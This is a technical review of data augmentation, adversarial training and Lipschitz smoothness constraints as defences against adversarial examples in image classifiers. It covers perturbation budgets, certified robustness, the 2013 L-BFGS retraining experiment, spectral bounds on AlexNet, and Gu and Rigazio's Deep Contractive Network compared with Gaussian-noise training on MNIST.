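# Data augmentation and smoothness constraints as defences against adversarial examples

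## Adversarial examples, augmentation and smoothness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. A person sees no difference, but the network they tested labelled the new picture a gibbon.

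Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Two kinds of defence recur in the literature: data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the data that keep their original labels, and smoothness constraints, which limit how fast the model's output may change as its input changes. Much of the work since 2013 has studied how well each protects a model and what happens when developers combine them.

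*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes evasion, where the attacker alters an input to a finished model, from poisoning, where the attacker plants bad samples in the training data. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion. A white-box attacker knows the model's design, weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Researchers usually evaluate defences against white-box attackers, which is the harder test.

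### The attacker's budget

An attacker with no limits could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, so the definition needs a limit on the size of the change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of defences, defines a change δ to an image x as successful if δ belongs to an allowed set and the model's top-scoring class at x + δ differs from the correct label. The allowed set usually contains every δ whose size, measured by a norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The choice of norm matters a good deal.

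CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. An 8-bit image file stores each number in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single number, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, allows an attacker to change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to eight steps. For example, a stored value of 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128.

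The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench sets its l2 budget for CIFAR-10 at 0.5. An attacker can use the whole budget to move one number by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every number by about 2.3 steps. Changing every number by the full 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, well over the l2 budget. Neither allowed set contains the other, so a score under one norm cannot substitute for a score under the other.

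An l-infinity budget of 8/255 is larger than Goodfellow and colleagues' original argument supports. They reasoned that if the file format discards everything below 1/255, a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Croce and colleagues instead rely on thresholds from earlier work, chosen so that the true label should stay the same anywhere inside the budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that l-infinity changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images. This objection mainly concerns how much the test reveals about deployed systems. Two defences tested at the same budget can still be compared, and Croce and colleagues themselves describe resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

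### Altered copies in the training data

Training adjusts a model's weights θ to make an average loss small. The loss ℓ for one image is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Over n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, ordinary training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ).

Augmentation puts an altered copy t(xᵢ) in place of the image, often a fresh one on each pass through the data, and keeps the label:

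(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(t(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ ).

Many methods add the two sums together so that training still covers the originals. The important question is how the developer chooses t.

Developers commonly augment training data with natural transformations, such as crops, shifts and mirror flips, because the same variation appears in the images the model will later process. However, these transformations can change individual pixel values by large amounts. Mirroring a photograph of a white dog on dark grass turns some light pixels dark and some dark pixels light, which far exceeds the attacker's limit of 8/255. A correct answer on the flipped copy is therefore no direct evidence of how the model handles images within that limit.

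Random noise within the budget rarely points in a harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves each number by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by about 0.96 in total. If each direction is random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by only about 0.017, some 55 times less. A model can therefore classify many noisy copies correctly and still fail on a copy whose changes line up with its weights.

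When the altered copies are adversarial examples made against the current model, the method is adversarial training. Here t depends on the image, the label and the weights, and the loss becomes

(1/n) Σ max ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ), with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε.

Since the weights change at every step, the developer has to keep making new adversarial examples. Unlike crops and flips, these examples would hardly ever occur naturally, but Goodfellow and colleagues value them because they expose flaws in the model's decision rule. Finding the maximum loss exactly for a deep network would take too much computation, so the developer uses an attack to get a good estimate. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack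 may not find the worst example.

### Limits on how fast the output changes

Smoothness methods leave the labels alone and act on the function itself, either by adding a penalty to the loss or by restricting the weights. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant. For a function F it is the smallest number L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

This is the global constant. A local Lipschitz constant only has to satisfy the same inequality for pairs of inputs inside a chosen region, such as all inputs within the attacker's budget of one image, so it is never larger than the global one.

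In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that the Lipschitz condition has to apply to the class scores. The predicted label jumps at the boundary between two classes, so it cannot satisfy the condition in any classifier with more than one possible answer. They also note that almost every standard feed-forward network, except those with attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant. After ordinary training, however, nobody knows its value, and estimates that take little compute tend to be far too large to be useful.

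A classifier with a single input shows how this differs from augmentation. The input x ranges from 0 to 1, and the model predicts A when its score F(x) is positive and B when it is negative. One training point at 0.50 has label A, and another at 0.25 has label B. With a perturbation budget of 0.10, the score should stay positive everywhere from 0.40 to 0.60.

Suppose ordinary training gives F(0.50) = 1 but F(0.45) = −0.5, so an attacker needs to move the input by only 0.05. The developer adds copies at 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, all with label A, and retraining brings the score to 1 at all five points. The loss is now small, but no term in it depends on F(0.475), which could well be −0.2. Adding more copies to narrow the gaps is easy when the input is a single number, but for an input of 3,072 numbers, a grid with five values per number has 5 to the power 3,072 points, a count with more than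 2,100 digits.

If the Lipschitz constant is capped at 20, a score of 1 cannot fall to zero over a distance of less than 1/20, or 0.05. Halfway between two neighbouring copies, the score is at least 1 − 20 × 0.025 = 0.5, so the whole interval from 0.40 to 0.60 is safe. The dip at 0.475 would need a slope of 48, which the cap rules out. Without the extra copies, the same cap protects only the interval from 0.45 to 0.55.

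A cap on the Lipschitz constant does not make predictions correct. The function F(x) = −1 has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is wrong at 0.50, so the training loss must still fit the scores to the labels. A small constant also means little by itself, because robustness depends on the size of the score relative to the constant. Under a cap of 4, the scores at 0.25 and 0.50 can differ by at most 1, but even scores as small as −0.5 and 0.5 keep each point safe out to 0.5/4 = 0.125, which is more than the budget. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the constant by ten and moves no boundary.

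The same thing happens in real networks, as measured by the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary network, ResNet-56, the margin was 10.2 at the image itself and fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 had a guaranteed safe distance of about 0.24 around the same image.

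Local constants can support much better guarantees than global ones. Suppose the single-input model's score is 1 at 0.50, changes at a rate of at most 2 between 0.40 and 0.60, and falls from 0.8 at 0.40 to −1 at 0.35. The fall has a slope of 36, so the global constant guarantees safety for no more than about 0.03 around 0.50. The local constant of 2 shows that the score never drops below 0.8 within the budget. However, the local constant must be established separately for each input, which takes heavy computation for a deep network. Many training methods instead penalise steepness at or near the training images. This encourages local smoothness but doesn't prove it, because the score can have a slope of zero at 0.50 and still fall sharply at 0.49.

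### Clean, robust and certified robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Security evaluations would ideally measure worst-case accuracy, the share that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce and colleagues explain that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on it.

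Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy within that budget, since a better attack might cause more errors. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images still classified correctly after the earlier ones. A weak or badly tuned attack overstates robust accuracy, as does gradient masking, where the model's gradients fail to guide the attack to adversarial examples that still exist.

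Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of label within the perturbation budget. It is a lower bound on the model's worst-case accuracy within that budget. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, call it verified robust accuracy. The definition requires correctness as well as a proof because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong.

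*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports all three measures for BRONet-M, a network built to have a bounded Lipschitz constant. Melis and colleagues report the same measures for two networks with identical architectures. They trained one, the "teacher", adversarially, and used it to help train the other, the "student", to be certifiable.

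| CIFAR-10 model | Budget | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-M (Lai and colleagues) | l2, 36/255 | 81.1% | 76.1% | 69.9% |
| BRONet-M | l2, 108/255 | 81.1% | 62.6% | 40.4% |
| Teacher (Melis and colleagues) | l-infinity, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | l-infinity, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At the smaller budget, the worst-case accuracy of BRONet-M is between 69.9% and 76.1%. The range reflects the 6.2% of images for which the attack found no adversarial example but the certificate could not rule one out. Tripling the budget increases this share to 22.2%.

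The teacher resists attack, but nobody can certify it. Its certified accuracy of about 0% rests on only ten images, none of which the verification program could settle within a limit of 1,000 seconds. This does not show that the teacher is vulnerable on those images. Programs of this kind calculate the range of values each layer could produce for any input within the budget. These ranges include combinations of values that no real input would produce, and in the simplest version of the method they widen with every layer. By the last layer they may be too wide to rule out a wrong label, even if no permitted change leads to one. Melis and colleagues trained the student partly to keep its ranges narrow. The student's certified accuracy is within one percentage point of its robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's.

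Brau and colleagues note that a short formula gives the exact distance from any input to the boundary of a linear classifier. For the linear model from earlier, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, consider an image with a score of 0.5. Changing every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 30.72 × ε, so the prediction is provably safe up to an ε of about 0.016, or just over 4/255. If no pixel value is already near the end of its scale, the same arithmetic proves that an adversarial example exists within 8/255.

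## Retraining on adversarial examples in 2013

No short formula gives the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of a deep network, so an attacker has to search for adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) described such a search in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which first circulated in 2013. As defences, they proposed retraining the network on the examples found and penalising how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. They retrained a small network this way but left the penalty as a suggestion.

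### The L-BFGS search

The search starts from an image x and a wrong label t that the attacker wants the network to give. Ideally it would return the smallest change r, measured in the l2 norm, for which the network labels x + r as t and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The limits on the pixel values form a box, which is why researchers call the search box-constrained. The requirement on the label is difficult to handle directly, because the label jumps at a class boundary and provides no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore used the loss for the target label in its place and minimised

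c‖r‖₂ + ℓ( f(x + r; θ), t ), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network gives label t a higher probability. The constant c sets the balance between them. A very large c leaves the image unchanged, while a very small c usually produces label t but with a larger change than necessary. The attacker should therefore repeat the minimisation for several values of c and look for the largest one at which the network still outputs t. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes raising c until an adversarial example appears and then, optionally, refining the value by bisection. That procedure does not suit the formula as written, in which raising c shrinks the change.

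For each value of c, an algorithm called L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden-Fletcher-Goldfarb-Shanno) minimises the function. Simple gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature, but for a CIFAR-10 image this would take a table of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, or about 9.4 million. L-BFGS approximates Newton's method without storing the full table. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how it estimates the curvature from stored gradients and positions from earlier steps. L-BFGS uses this estimate to choose the direction of the next step. It tries the full step length first and accepts a length only if the function has fallen enough and its slope has flattened enough.

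The search doesn't always find the smallest possible change, because the loss of a deep network has many local minima and L-BFGS may stop at one that is not the lowest. A successful search proves that an adversarial example exists at the distance found, but there may be a closer one. A failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

Goodfellow and colleagues report that the search reliably found adversarial examples, and that on some datasets people could not see any difference between the original and altered images. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of the examples also fooled other networks, including some with different numbers of layers and some trained on different data. Since the examples did not depend only on one network's weights, it was plausible that training on them would improve a network more generally.

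### The case for examples made against the model

Developers in 2013 already trained image networks on deformed copies of their data. Szegedy and colleagues argued that these deformations are statistically inefficient. Copies of the same image are highly correlated, so each new one adds little information. Developers also draw them from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of what the network has already learned. If a network classifies 999 out of every 1,000 shifted copies correctly, ordinary augmentation still uses most of its computation on images that the network handles well. A search for adversarial examples instead targets images that the current network misclassifies.

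Szegedy and colleagues compared their proposal to hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of finding training examples that a model gets wrong and training further with more emphasis on them. Hard-negative mining selects existing images, whereas the L-BFGS search creates new ones.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" near the data that random sampling would almost never hit. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this picture a year later, after moving an image in a single harmful direction and finding that the wrong labels persisted over a wide, continuous range of distances. They argued that the direction of the change matters far more than the exact point it reaches. Both accounts support training on examples chosen to fool the model, since a random change is unlikely to land in a small pocket or line up with a harmful direction. The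 second account gives more reason for optimism about retraining, because correcting the model's response to one direction could remove a whole region of adversarial examples, whereas a developer would have to remove isolated pockets one by one.

### The retraining experiment

Szegedy and colleagues tested retraining on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their network was small even for the time, with two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output per digit. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the original training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made against the current weights. By the definition used here, this was already a form of adversarial training.

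The retrained network misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the test images. A network of the same size misclassified 1.6% with weight decay alone, which penalises large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The retrained network also used weight decay but not dropout, so 1.6% is the closer comparison.

The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the retrained network made fewer than 120 mistakes, compared with about 160 for weight decay and about 130 for dropout. The improvement over weight decay is reasonably large, but the improvement over dropout could be as small as about ten images, and the number of mistakes would vary by about that much on another test set of the same size. The experiment is therefore better evidence that retraining can act as a regulariser, a method that helps a network generalise to new data, than that it works better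 than dropout.

Szegedy and colleagues improved the test error only when they made adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer as well as for the input images. For the first hidden layer, they passed an image through the layer, recorded the 100 numbers it produced, and searched for a small change to those numbers that made the later layers give a wrong answer. They then trained the later layers on the altered numbers with the original label. They kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer and alternated between them during training. In their early observations, examples for the higher layers helped considerably more than examples for the input or the lower layers.

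This makes it harder to treat the experiment as evidence for a defence. An attacker can change only the image, and perhaps no change within the allowed size would produce the altered values at a hidden layer. Some of the training may therefore have protected the later layers against changes that no attacker could cause. Training on altered hidden-layer values also did nothing to stop the first layer from magnifying a small change in the image.

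Later attempts to perturb hidden layers gave inconsistent results. The 2013 network used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a network's units have no upper limit, training makes their outputs so large that a change of fixed size no longer matters. Altering the input usually worked better. Rotating the hidden outputs instead of adding to them avoided the problem of scale, but it regularised the network much less than altering the input did. On networks with saturating units, altering the hidden layers worked about as well as altering the input.

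The more serious limitation is that the reported 1.2% is ordinary test error, which measures clean accuracy rather than robust accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues did not report results from a fresh L-BFGS search against the retrained network. Measuring robust accuracy would have required new attacks on the final weights, because examples from earlier in training were made against a different network.

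Generating adversarial examples with L-BFGS took too much computation for other researchers to settle the matter quickly. Suppose a search takes 20 steps for each of five values of c. One adversarial example then requires at least 100 forward and backward passes through the network, while an ordinary training image requires one. Refreshing an example for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images would take at least six million passes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) says the L-BFGS attack has a high success rate but requires a lot of computation, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write that it does not scale to large datasets. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, nobody had shown that L-BFGS retraining could beat dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark, partly because the computation required made extensive experiments difficult. The method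 became practical only in 2014, when they introduced a faster way to generate adversarial examples.

### Bounds for each layer

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a cause of the instability in the weights. A deep network applies its layers one after another, so if layer k can lengthen a change in its input by a factor of at most Lₖ, the whole network can lengthen it by at most

L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

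They derived each factor from the layer's weights. A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. For two inputs x and x + r, the constants cancel, so the difference before taking the maximum is Wr. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two outputs further apart, so the length of the final difference is at most ‖W‖‖r‖. Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The approach is called spectral analysis because it uses these singular values. For a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, they computed ‖W‖ with a Fourier transform.

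They applied the method to AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation for the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet.

| AlexNet layer | Szegedy and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 0.26 |
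| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 6.78 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 6.54 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 13.39 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 16.09 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | – |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | – |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | – |
| Product, convolutional layers | about 15,900 | about 2,510 |
| Product, all eight layers | about 790,000 | – |

The product of 790,000 leaves out AlexNet's normalization layers, which rescale the outputs of some layers and have their own bounds. It also assumes that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, never increases distances. This is true when the patches do not overlap, but AlexNet's do. The figure is therefore an upper bound only for the eight listed layers in sequence, not for the complete network.

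Even so, a bound of 790,000 is far too large to certify anything useful. If the vector of class scores changes by at most 790,000 times the length of r, the gap between two scores changes by at most √2 times that. An image with a margin of 10 is therefore guaranteed safe only within a distance of about 0.000009. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is less than a four-hundredth of the smallest change that an 8-bit file can record in a single colour value.

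Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large upper bound on the Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. The true constant could be anywhere below the bound. The evidence that AlexNet had adversarial examples was the ones the L-BFGS search found.

Later measurements by Zou and colleagues suggest that the product greatly overstates how much AlexNet's output can change near real photographs. For each of 500 images from the ImageNet photograph collection, they removed the inactive units from the weight matrices and calculated the largest singular value of what remained. The highest local constant they found was 1.44, about 1,700 times below their product of 2,510. This is an estimate rather than a guaranteed maximum, since another image could have a higher constant.

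They give two reasons for the gap. First, the direction a layer stretches most may be one that earlier layers never produce. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged and have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Second, pooling and setting negative values to zero tend to bring outputs closer together. Zou and colleagues checked this by comparing random pairs of photographs. When they removed the step that sets negative values to zero, the largest ratio of output change to input change rose from 0.0073 to 0.091.

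However, a local constant of 1.44 did not make AlexNet robust. Zou and colleagues moved 50 images in the direction that most affected the network's features, and changed the labels with an l2 distance of around 1,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255. That is about 2.5 per value across the roughly 155,000 values in an AlexNet input. In one case the label changed from "king snake" to "loggerhead turtle". Their constants also describe only the convolutional features, and the fully connected layers that follow can magnify a change further.

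Tighter proofs have to take the input into account. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, tracked which units output zero near a given image and obtained local bounds tighter than the global ones. They reported the largest proven safe distances then known for AlexNet and VGG-16, another large image classifier.

### The proposed penalty

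Szegedy and colleagues suggested adding a penalty on each layer's bound to the training loss. They did not test it, but a simple version would minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) + λ Σ ‖Wₖ‖,

where the second sum runs over the layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay is not a substitute, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. A 100 by 100 matrix that leaves every vector unchanged has a sum of squares of 100 and a largest singular value of 1. A matrix that multiplies a single direction by 10 and sends all others to zero has the same sum of squares, but its largest singular value is 10. Weight decay treats the two alike, while the proposed penalty is ten times larger for the second.

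Unlike retraining, the penalty requires no attack, and it restricts the network everywhere. However, it only encourages small bounds, whereas later researchers fixed them at a chosen value by building the constraint into the layers. The bounds would also have to be very small to be useful, since eight layers with a bound of 2 each still give a product of 256. Finally, the penalty applies to the bounds and not to the network's actual Lipschitz constant, so the two layers that together leave every input unchanged would have a penalty of 20λ, even though there is no magnification to remove.

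## Gaussian noise and the Deep Contractive Network

A year after Szegedy and colleagues suggested their penalty, Gu and Rigazio (*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2014) trained networks with a related penalty. They compared it with Gaussian noise, a common form of augmentation that adds a separate random number to each pixel value. The numbers follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ, so with σ = 0.1 most pixel values change by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

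Gu and Rigazio used the L-BFGS search to attack four small MNIST networks. Two were fully connected, with two hidden layers of either 100 or 200 units each. The others were a convolutional network and a network based on an autoencoder. To save computation, they used the same value of c for every image, chosen to keep the changes small while fooling the network on more than 99% of images. Because the attack was designed to succeed on almost every image, the useful result is the average distortion, which measures the size of the change the attack needed. For the four ordinary networks, it was between 0.084 and 0.098.

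Gu and Rigazio's printed formula for distortion gives the mean squared change per pixel. By that formula, a distortion of 0.087 means a typical change of about 0.3 per pixel, which would be easy to see, but they describe the changes as tiny. They may have left out a square root, in which case the typical change is 0.087 per pixel and the l2 length is about 2.4. The defences rank the same either way, but the gains are only about half as large if the printed formula is correct.

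### Cleaning the input with an autoencoder

Gu and Rigazio first tried to remove the adversarial change before the image reached the classifier. A light blur cut the error on adversarial examples from about 100% to between 43.5% and 68.3%, but raised the error on unaltered images by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Adding noise at prediction time also corrected some of the misclassifications.

Autoencoders worked much better. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, often through a narrow middle layer that forces it to discard detail. Gu and Rigazio's had layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units. They trained it to turn adversarial examples back into the original images and to leave unaltered images unchanged. Putting the autoencoder in front of each classifier reduced the error on adversarial examples made against that classifier to between 2.2% and 2.7%. Even when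 the autoencoder had learned from examples made against a different network, the error was at most 9.2%.

They also trained denoising autoencoders to remove random noise, without using any adversarial examples. The classifiers' error on adversarial examples was between 4.9% and 11.5% with noise of σ = 0.1, and between 10.0% and 16.3% with σ = 0.5.

A result proved in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) likely explains this success. When the noise is small, the optimal denoising autoencoder moves each input slightly in the direction where the data's probability density rises fastest. If an adversarial change takes an image away from typical digits, the autoencoder will therefore tend to move it back.

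All these error rates were measured with attacks that didn't take the autoencoder into account. But an autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a longer network, and an attacker can compute gradients through both parts. Gu and Rigazio ran a new attack on each combined network, using the autoencoders trained on adversarial examples. The average distortion was only 0.038 to 0.051, compared with 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone, so the defence had made the networks easier to attack. They report the same weakness for the autoencoders trained on Gaussian noise, but give no distortions.

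Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder has more blind spots because its training ignores the classification task. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. The autoencoder learns to undo a fixed set of changes, and its training does not limit its response to others. If it magnifies some other small change, the classifier can magnify the result again. They concluded that a defence has to train the whole network together and make its final output insensitive to small changes in the input.

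### A penalty on the Jacobian

They proposed the Deep Contractive Network, an ordinary classifier with an extra term in the loss. The term uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For 784 pixel values and ten class scores, the Jacobian has 7,840 entries. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than its largest singular value, so a small norm at an image limits how much a very small change in any direction can affect the outputs.

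Gu and Rigazio took the idea from contractive autoencoders, which have a similar penalty on their hidden layer. Ideally, they would have minimised

Σ [ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) + λ ‖∂f/∂x‖ ],

with the sum over the training images, the Jacobian evaluated at each image, and λ setting the strength of the penalty. They considered this too expensive and replaced the single Jacobian with one for each layer:

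Σ [ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) + Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖ ],

where hⱼ is the output of layer j and h₀ is the image. The Jacobian of a single layer is easy to obtain. For a layer that computes max(0, Wx + b), it is the matrix W with the rows of all inactive units set to zero. By the chain rule, the full Jacobian is the product of the layer Jacobians, and its Frobenius norm is at most the product of theirs. Making every layer's norm small therefore makes the full norm small.

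The reverse does not hold, because the layer-wise penalty also discourages layers whose large Jacobians cancel each other. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that their approximation does not guarantee the best solution to the original problem and limits what the network can represent. They leave the size of this loss for later study.

The contractive penalty depends only on the slopes at the training images, unlike the bounds that Szegedy and colleagues proposed to penalise. It is less pessimistic because it ignores directions that a layer could stretch only for very different inputs, but like other penalties on local steepness, it provides no guarantee. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, notes that a contractive penalty encourages robustness only to infinitesimal changes. For example, a unit whose input is just below zero at a training image adds nothing to the penalty, however large its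 weights. A small change to the image can switch the unit on, and its weights then affect the output in full.

### Small noise as a penalty

Training with Gaussian noise has nearly the same effect as a penalty on the full Jacobian, provided the noise is small. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed this long before anyone studied adversarial examples in deep networks. Consider a network with a single output y(x), a target t and the squared error ½(y − t)². If ξ is the noise added to the input, a second-order expansion gives

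y(x + ξ) ≈ y + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The noise in each pixel has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and the noise in one pixel is uncorrelated with the noise in any other. Averaging the error over the noise therefore removes every term that contains a single ξᵢ or the product of two different ones. To order σ², this leaves

½(y − t)² + (σ²/2) Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (σ²/2)(y − t) Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ².

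The first term is the ordinary error. The middle term, σ²/2 times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, penalises steepness at the training data. The last term is awkward because it can be negative.

Bishop's main result is that the last part is negligible at the minimum when σ is small. Without noise, the output that minimises the squared error at x is the average of the targets that occur with that input. Noise shifts this best output only by an amount of order σ², so the last part, averaged over the targets, is of order σ⁴. With several outputs, the same argument applies to each, and their penalties add up.

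The result depends on several assumptions:

- The noise is small enough to ignore the higher-order terms, has a mean of zero, and is uncorrelated with equal variance across the inputs.
- The output has second derivatives. This is true of sigmoid networks, but not of networks with max(0, ·) units at the points where a unit switches on.
- There is plenty of data, and the network is flexible enough to reach the average target.

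Even then, the noisy loss and the penalised loss share only their minimum. They can differ elsewhere, so if training stops early, a network trained on one may differ from a network trained on the other.

Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, a loss based on the logarithm of the predicted probability y. Bishop obtained a similar penalty for this loss, with each squared derivative of y divided by y(1 − y). If the network computes y by applying the logistic function to a raw score, this equals the squared derivative of the raw score multiplied by y(1 − y). The multiplier is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.99, so noise does little to flatten the score where the network is confident.

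Gu and Rigazio state that training with noise becomes equivalent to their full-Jacobian objective as σ approaches zero, citing Alain and Bengio, who proved a version for autoencoders. This is slightly imprecise, because the derivation gives a squared norm, while their printed formula has no square, and because the weight of the penalty shrinks with the noise, to only 0.005 at σ = 0.1. A developer who wants a stronger penalty has to add more noise, and eventually the small-noise approximation fails. With an explicit penalty, the developer can choose the weight λ freely.

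They preferred an explicit penalty for efficiency, since noise requires many passes through the data. A rough calculation supports this. For a single output, the squared first-order change caused by one draw of noise has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean, so estimating the penalty at one image to within about 10% would take around 200 noisy copies, while a formula gives it exactly. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem, 2019) later used a formula for a network's average output under noise to avoid sampling altogether. In most of its experiments, this improved resistance to Gaussian noise more than adding 3 to 21 times as much noisy data did.

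A developer can also add noise to the hidden layers. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, showed that this adds one penalty for each noisy layer, on the Jacobian from that layer to the network's output. The Deep Contractive Network penalises only the Jacobian from each layer to the next. Camuto and colleagues found that their penalty was larger than the higher-order terms it leaves out at every noise level they tried, although they checked this only at the start of training. Networks trained with the penalty had a similar test loss throughout training to those trained with the noise.

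### The comparison on MNIST

Gu and Rigazio compared the methods on the network with two hidden layers of 200 units. They used σ = 0.1 wherever they added noise in training.

| Training of the 200-200-10 network | Clean error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 0.087 |
| Noise on the input | 1.8% | 0.095 |
| Noise on the input and all hidden layers | 2.0% | 0.099 |
| Contractive penalty | 2.0% | 0.102 |
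| Contractive penalty and noise on the input | 2.2% | 0.108 |

The penalty increased the average distortion by about 17%, noise on the input increased it by about 9%, and using both increased it by about 24%. This is early evidence that a smoothness penalty and augmentation can work together, even though in theory small noise acts as much the same kind of penalty.

The evidence that the penalty is better than noise is weak. The penalty and noise at all layers had the same clean error of 2.0%, and their distortions differ by only 3%. Gu and Rigazio do not report repeated training runs, so chance could explain a difference of this size. They also report only one noise level for training, and a larger σ might have raised the distortion further. Clean error tends to rise with distortion across the methods, from about 160 mistakes on the 10,000 test images to about 220. Some of the differences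 in distortion may therefore reflect how much clean accuracy each method gave up, rather than how much robustness it gained for a given loss of accuracy.

Results for the other networks varied. For the network with 100 units per layer, the penalty raised the distortion from 0.084 to 0.107 and the clean error from 1.8% to 2.3%. For the convolutional network, the distortion rose from 0.095 to 0.106 and the clean error from 0.9% to 1.2%. The network based on an autoencoder had the smallest increase in distortion, from 0.098 to 0.106, but its clean error stayed at 2.0%.

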